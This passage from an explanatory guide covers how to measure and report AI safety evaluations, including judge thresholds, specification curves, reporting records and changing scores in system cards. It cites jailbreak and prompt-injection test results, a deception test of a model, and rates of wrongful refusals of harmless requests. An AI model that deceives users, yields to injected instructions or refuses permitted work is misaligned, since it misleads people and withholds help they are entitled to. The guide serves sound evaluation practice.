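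Many papers plot an ROC curve, which shows the share of unsafe responses a filter catches against the share of harmless ones it blocks. The area under the curve is the probability that the filter scores a random unsafe response higher than a random harmless one. This area is a poor basis for choosing a filter, because it includes thresholds nobody would use. If a company can accept blocking at most 1% of harmless responses, only the part of the curve up to 1% matters, and the filter with the larger total area may be worse there. Comparing two filters at one threshold each can also mislead, because one may be set to block more. The comparison is fair when both block the same share of harmless responses.

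The measured failure rate also depends on the judge's threshold. Chouldechova and colleagues plot how the rate changes as a judge moves along an ROC curve with an AUC of 0.91. A stricter threshold raises the rate and a more lenient one lowers it, even though the judge's ability to separate safe from unsafe responses stays the same. A plot that compares models should therefore state the judge's threshold as well as the temperature.

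### The specification curve

When a sweep has too many settings for a grid, a specification curve can show all the results together with the choices that produced them. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson described it in *Specification curve analysis* (2020) as a way to check whether a research finding depends on how somebody analysed the data. To draw one from the eight invented configurations, the team would:

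1. Calculate the failure rate and interval for each configuration.
2. Sort the configurations from the lowest rate to the highest.
3. Plot them from left to right as dots with intervals.
4. Add a strip underneath with one row per setting, and mark the value that each configuration used.
5. Draw a horizontal line at the configuration the company currently ships, and a band showing how much the rate moves between reruns.

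The dots and the strip would line up like this:

| Failure rate | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | ● | | ● | | ● | ● | | |
| Temperature 0.3 | ● | ● | | | ● | | ● | |
| Reasoning on | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | |

The marks for reasoning fill the left half and leave the right half empty, which matches the jump from 3.0% to 6.5%. The marks for the other two settings are scattered, so those settings matter much less.

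Sorting always produces a rising curve, even from noise. If all eight configurations had a true failure rate of 5% and 1,000 independent responses each, the sorted dots would still typically climb from about 4% to 6%. Readers should look for patterns in the strip and compare the climb with the rerun band.

The method was originally meant to test a claim under different reasonable analyses. To test the claim that the new prompt reduces failures, the team would plot the difference in failure rate between the two prompts. It would vary the judge, the threshold for an unsafe response and the treatment of empty responses, which gives eight specifications if each has two options. If the new prompt looks better in all eight, the claim doesn't depend on those choices. But all eight specifications use the same responses, so they aren't independent confirmations. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore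 also propose testing the curve as a whole. The team could randomly swap the "old" and "new" labels within each request, redraw the curve thousands of times, and count how often the shuffled data favour one prompt as consistently as the real data do.

Fogliato and colleagues drew a specification curve for their deception test of GPT-5.5. Each point is the share of conversations that complied with the rules under one combination of conversation type, simulated user, judge and required evidence. Colour shows the judge, and shape the simulated user. Vertical lines show 90% intervals, and a dashed line marks the baseline of 82% compliance. A strip at the bottom shows which combination each point represents.

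The figure shows clearly that the judge matters, but its shaded band needs careful reading. The band runs from 81% to 83% and covers only repeated calls to the judge on the same conversations. New conversations from the same scenarios gave 82% to 87%, so a point at 86% is outside the band but within ordinary variation. Fogliato and colleagues state that the band is not an uncertainty interval, but many readers will probably use it as one.

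Some of the points are also subsets of the data rather than alternative measures of the whole. Compliance was 77% when the simulated user stated something false and 87% when the user asked for an official statement. Each conversation type had 30 scenarios, so the gap is about three conversations, and a 90% interval around the 77% runs from roughly 62% to 87%.

The range of a specification curve depends on which specifications the team includes. Adding five lenient judges would put more points at one end and shift the median even if the model stayed the same. The team should therefore fix the list of specifications before seeing the results and avoid treating the middle of the curve as the best estimate. A conclusion that holds across the whole curve can still be wrong if every judge on the list makes the same mistake.

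## Writing the report and checking someone else's

A reader can't check the team's 8.0% without knowing how the team measured it, and a plot leaves most of that out. This record for the invented sweep contains the minimum that a report should provide:

| Item | Entry for the invented sweep |
|---|---|
| What the rate counts | Single responses that the judge labelled unsafe, as counts out of 1,000 |
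| Attempts | 5 responses to each of 200 harmful requests per configuration, with no early stopping |
| Model and dates | Version of August 14, 2026, tested from September 7 to 11 with the configurations in random order |
| Fixed settings | Production filters off, answers limited to 2,000 tokens, full text of both system prompts attached |
| Judge | Version, instructions and threshold frozen on September 4. Under the first configuration, reviewers confirmed 71 of 80 flagged responses and found 2 unsafe ones among 200 unflagged. Under the last, they confirmed 10 of 20 and found none among 200 |
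| Exclusions | None. A server outage interrupted 12 responses, and the team collected them again |
| Configurations run | Eight, all reported, plus a pilot with 20 requests |
| Decided in advance | The requests, the judge and three comparisons, one per setting. The team added the test for wrongful refusals later |
| Logs | One line per response, with the request number, harm category, configuration, attempt, time, judge's label and any human label |

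Counts let readers calculate their own intervals. Readers also need to know how many configurations the team ran, because otherwise they can't tell whether it ran 36 and reported only the best eight.

A plan made in advance is more convincing if outsiders can check its date, for example in a public registry where the team posted it before collecting any responses. The team can still change the plan later. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends documenting each change to a test, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

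The smallest useful log is a table with one row per request and one column per configuration, where each cell gives the number of unsafe responses, from 0 to 5. For the team's sweep, that is 1,600 numbers. Readers can use them to calculate the any-of-5 rate, union coverage, clustered intervals and paired differences, which they can't calculate from eight percentages alone.

Full transcripts let other people apply a different judge or look for different failures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a test of customer service agents in which a language model checked the transcripts against a list of rules. The most common violation was incorrect charges and refunds, which would not have shown up in the agents' accuracy scores.

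### A replacement for the team's claim

Instead of crediting the new prompt with the whole drop from 8% to 2%, the team could publish this table and paragraph:

| Prompt, temperature, reasoning | Unsafe responses per 1,000 | 95% interval | Wrongful refusals per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 1.0, off | 80 | 5.4% to 11.7% | 30 |
| New, 1.0, off (current product) | 70 | 4.6% to 10.5% | 90 |
| Old, 0.3, off | 75 | 5.0% to 11.1% | 30 |
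| New, 0.3, off | 65 | 4.2% to 9.9% | 90 |
| Old, 1.0, on | 30 | 1.6% to 5.6% | 40 |
| New, 1.0, on | 25 | 1.2% to 5.0% | 100 |
| Old, 0.3, on | 24 | 1.2% to 4.9% | 40 |
| New, 0.3, on | 20 | 0.9% to 4.3% | 100 |

> With the old prompt, temperature 1.0 and reasoning off, the judge labelled 80 of 1,000 responses unsafe (8.0%). With the new prompt, temperature 0.3 and reasoning on, it labelled 20 of 1,000 unsafe (2.0%). The difference is 6.0 points, with a 95% interval of 2.5 to 9.5. Reasoning accounts for at least 4.5 of those points. With the other settings equal, the new prompt lowered the failure rate by 0.4 to 1.0 points, too little for this test to distinguish from chance, and raised wrongful refusals by 6 points. Human review suggests that about half of the 20 flags are false alarms. The intervals allow for repeated responses to the same request, but not for the judge's errors. All the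 failure rates come from deliberately harmful requests and don't estimate how often ordinary users see unsafe responses.

The interval for the difference doesn't use the pairing of requests. If the company wants one sentence for its website, it could truthfully write, "Turning on reasoning cut unsafe responses to our harmful test requests by about two-thirds."

### Existing guidance

The US government's guidance on this kind of reporting, NIST AI 800-2, still seems to be a draft. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI released it on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31. The international guidance, published in July, still links to the draft. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

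According to Princeton University's comment, the draft advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual test items beside the averages, and qualify their claims. The draft treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want the draft to go further and make it a basic requirement to repeat runs and report the variation between them.

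The draft mainly covers capability tests, though it notes that many of its practices also suit other properties. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science explicitly excludes adversarial testing and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A safety team can still use most of the advice, because failure rates, like accuracy scores, need an interval and a validated judge.

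STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations in system cards, is more specific. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in consultation with 23 experts and describe it in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities that could help somebody build a weapon, and it is used to judge how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is.

Many of its 28 criteria match the minimum record, including the number of test items, the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the number of runs and any comparison of the automated judge with other graders. Others go beyond it, such as the criteria that developers should state which results would prove their conclusions wrong, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about the interpretation. However, the summary checklist has no entry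 for excluded runs or for results on individual items.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in its summary, at least one report fully met eight, and at least one partly met another eight. None of the reports met the other seven, which included giving an example question. All three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so they are evidence only of past practice.

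One case in that comparison shows why the exact version of a test matters. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on virology questions with a single correct choice, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required finding every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI made no error, since it had stated which version it used and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But anyone who relied on the equal scores would have missed a real improvement.

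### Guidelines for adversarial tests, and the objections

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), which studies research papers on adversarial testing, has the guidelines closest to the team's work. It recommends larger test sets, equal budgets for the attacks in a comparison, several judges, and a manual check of around 100 responses for each new attack or defence. It also recommends reporting wrongful refusals and sampling responses at realistic temperatures.

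They also want papers to document details that many authors leave out. In one experiment, they ran the same attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable implementations. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% without a system message.

Even in that experiment, it is easy to attribute a difference in success rate to the wrong setting. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, lowered the success rate by only 6 points, from 77% to 71%, when both runs used the same chat template, the fixed text that marks where each message begins and ends. Beyer and colleagues report that the quantized model's success rate was 14% lower, but that figure compares 85% with 71%, from two runs that also used different templates. Readers can work this out because the paper lists the settings for every run.

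Beyer and colleagues also present arguments against their own position. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of model queries per request, so requiring larger test sets would make the research harder for groups with little money. Fifty requests can be enough to demonstrate a large effect. Imperfect judges may be the only practical option, and machine learning has often progressed despite flawed measurements.

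Testing thousands of requests is expensive, which is a good reason not to demand it of every academic paper. But small test sets shift some of the work to other researchers, who have to rerun old methods on their own selection of requests before they can compare anything. The argument from past progress is weaker for a release decision, because researchers can correct a misleading result over several years, while a release reviewer may have to act on it within a week. None of the objections applies to writing down the settings, which takes almost no effort.

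### Requests that are too dangerous to publish

Some of the team's requests concern weapons, and printing them could help someone misuse a model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving such sensitive details out of the public report, giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from it. When Reed and colleagues scored the three system cards, they accepted security as a reason for withholding a detail only if the report included such a statement.

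The statement should specify what the third party did. Reading a summary of the methods is much weaker evidence than inspecting the requests and recalculating the failure rate from the logs.

Developers can also publish an example with the dangerous parts removed. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test with 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that, without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

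The team can publish its 1,600 counts without revealing any of the requests. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the file of requests, a short code that changes if anybody edits the file. An auditor who later sees the file can use the hash to confirm that it is the original. If a system prompt is sensitive, the public table can call it "prompt A" and the third party can hold the text. The record should list what the team withheld and why, because otherwise readers can't tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

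Even harmless test items may need to stay private, since developers could train models on them. For this reason, Scale AI keeps the data private for DualChem, its test of chemistry questions with both legitimate and dangerous uses. FedScoop could still report the number of questions (600), what they cover and who reviewed them.

### Reading a current system card

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra contains a good part of the minimum record. One of its safety tables covers jailbreaks, adversarial prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. For that table, the card provides:

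| Item | What the card provides |
|---|---|
| What the rate counts | Share of attacks in which the model refused to give unsafe assistance |
| Requests | A fixed set on biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models |
| Overlap with training | Half the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use to generate training data |
| Safeguards | Production safeguards off |
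| Uncertainty | 95% confidence intervals |
| Older models | Scores may come from later versions than those at launch |
| Limits | Earlier models' results do not represent real traffic |
| Corrections | A dated change log for the whole card |

The card uses different units elsewhere, so readers have to check the unit for each result. In a test with attackers who adapt over several messages, the model passes only if it withstands all *k* attacks allowed, so the failure rate is an any-of-*k* rate.

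The card gives an average per query for prompt injection, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. The share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the attackers' success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. That is a large reduction, but if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would still have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

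The card also states that Astra performed on par with or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across all safety evaluations. Astra scored lower on one measure, hateful content in tests with images, and OpenAI notes that the drop was not statistically significant. Reporting the drop was good practice, but a reader who cares about this category also needs the confidence interval for the difference.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different levels of safeguards. A failure rate for "the model" would be ambiguous, so each result has to be labeled with the version. Anthropic's summary of the safety results for Claude Opus 5 rightly describes both how the model handled harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones.

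### What a reader may conclude from 91.5% and 59%

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, while Sol refused 59%. If every response that wasn't a refusal was unsafe, the failure rates are 8.5% and 41%, a difference of 32.5 points.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Even with only 50 independent prompts per model, its 95% interval would run from about 17 to 48 points.

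The choice of prompts is a bigger concern. If OpenAI assembled this set the way it assembled the one in the system card, the attacker models wrote the prompts to break earlier GPT models. Such a set puts the older model at a disadvantage because it concentrates on known weaknesses of earlier models. OpenAI says in the card that it expects the older models to have lower refusal rates for this reason. Results for the held-out attacker's prompts alone would show whether Astra had merely learned to resist the attacker used in its training, but Sol would still be at a disadvantage if both attackers targeted older models.

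Astra could also have scored well by refusing more requests of every kind. OpenAI reports in the card that Astra was less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests, which is evidence against this. That finding may not apply to legitimate security work, which can look very similar to an attack.

A reader may therefore conclude that Astra refuses the requests in this set much more often than Sol. The figures don't show that Sol helps with 41% of real attempts at cyber misuse or that Astra is almost five times as safe against new attacks. Testing the second claim would require fresh attacks on both models with the same budget for each.

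### Scores that changed after publication

OpenAI published its launch page for Astra on September 3, 2026, withdrew it, and put it back online later that afternoon with different scores. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that several figures changed more than once:

| Result | First version | Later on September 3 | September 4 |
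|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model presents false information as fact. In the second version, Astra's rate had halved, falling from a third of Sol's to about a fifth. The difference between the two models had also shrunk, from 8.0 to 7.4 points, so whether the change made Astra look better relative to Sol depends on whether a reader compares the ratio of their rates or the difference.

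FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and Astra's score on it stayed at 97.6%. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 41 problems, with Astra getting 40 right and Fable getting 36, then 32, then 34. If each score comes from a single run on 41 problems, Fable's fall of almost ten points is a difference of four problems. The Wilson interval for 34 of 41 runs from 69% to 91%, which includes all three of Fable's scores. Publishing the counts would have made it obvious that so few problems separated these scores.

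Another change may have come from switching the configuration. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the live page gave 99.99%. In ARC Prize's grid of results, Astra's scores at maximum and "high" reasoning effort nearly matched those two figures. According to Forlini, the page had a disclaimer that scores were the highest achieved at any effort level, so different models' scores may come from different levels.

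OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the scaffold and the run, and that it had made fixes so that the figures represented its best estimates. Some of the changes also helped a competitor. Fable's score on a medical test rose from 56.6% to 58.1%. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said that late changes were not unusual, but that companies should report what had changed about the test. The changes don't prove that OpenAI manipulated its results, but readers couldn't tell a corrected mistake from a second run.

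The same article quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who said that the system card did not even give the number of items in the hallucination test. That is an omission, and the 4.2% may still be accurate. A figure that doesn't match the measurement, like the mislabelled bar at the GPT-5 launch, is an error. Readers can ask for missing information, but they should stop using a figure that is wrong.

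If the team ran its last configuration again and got 16 failures instead of 20, it should report both runs or combine them as 36 failures in 2,000 responses (1.8%). The second run doesn't correct the first, so replacing 2.0% with 1.6% would mean choosing the luckier result.

OpenAI handled later changes to the system card better. Its log records the date and cause of the HealthBench correction. When OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests, it added a note to the main text and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, so readers can tell the new results from the old ones. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports the result of a recheck as a count. After it removed leaks and reran 11 problems, 8 were still correct.

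A good correction contains the date, the old and new values, the cause, and any effect on the conclusions. Suppose the team discovers a mistake in its script after publication. It could write:

> Version 1.1 (October 12, 2026) corrects the number of unsafe responses with the new prompt, temperature 0.3 and reasoning on from 20 to 23 per 1,000. The script had counted three unreadable verdicts as safe, and the judge labelled all three responses unsafe when the team reran it. The team checked the other seven configurations and found no similar cases. Reasoning still accounts for most of the reduction in failures.

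The old version should remain available, because other people may already have quoted it. Forlini could trace the changes to the Astra page largely because an internet archive had saved six copies of it that afternoon.
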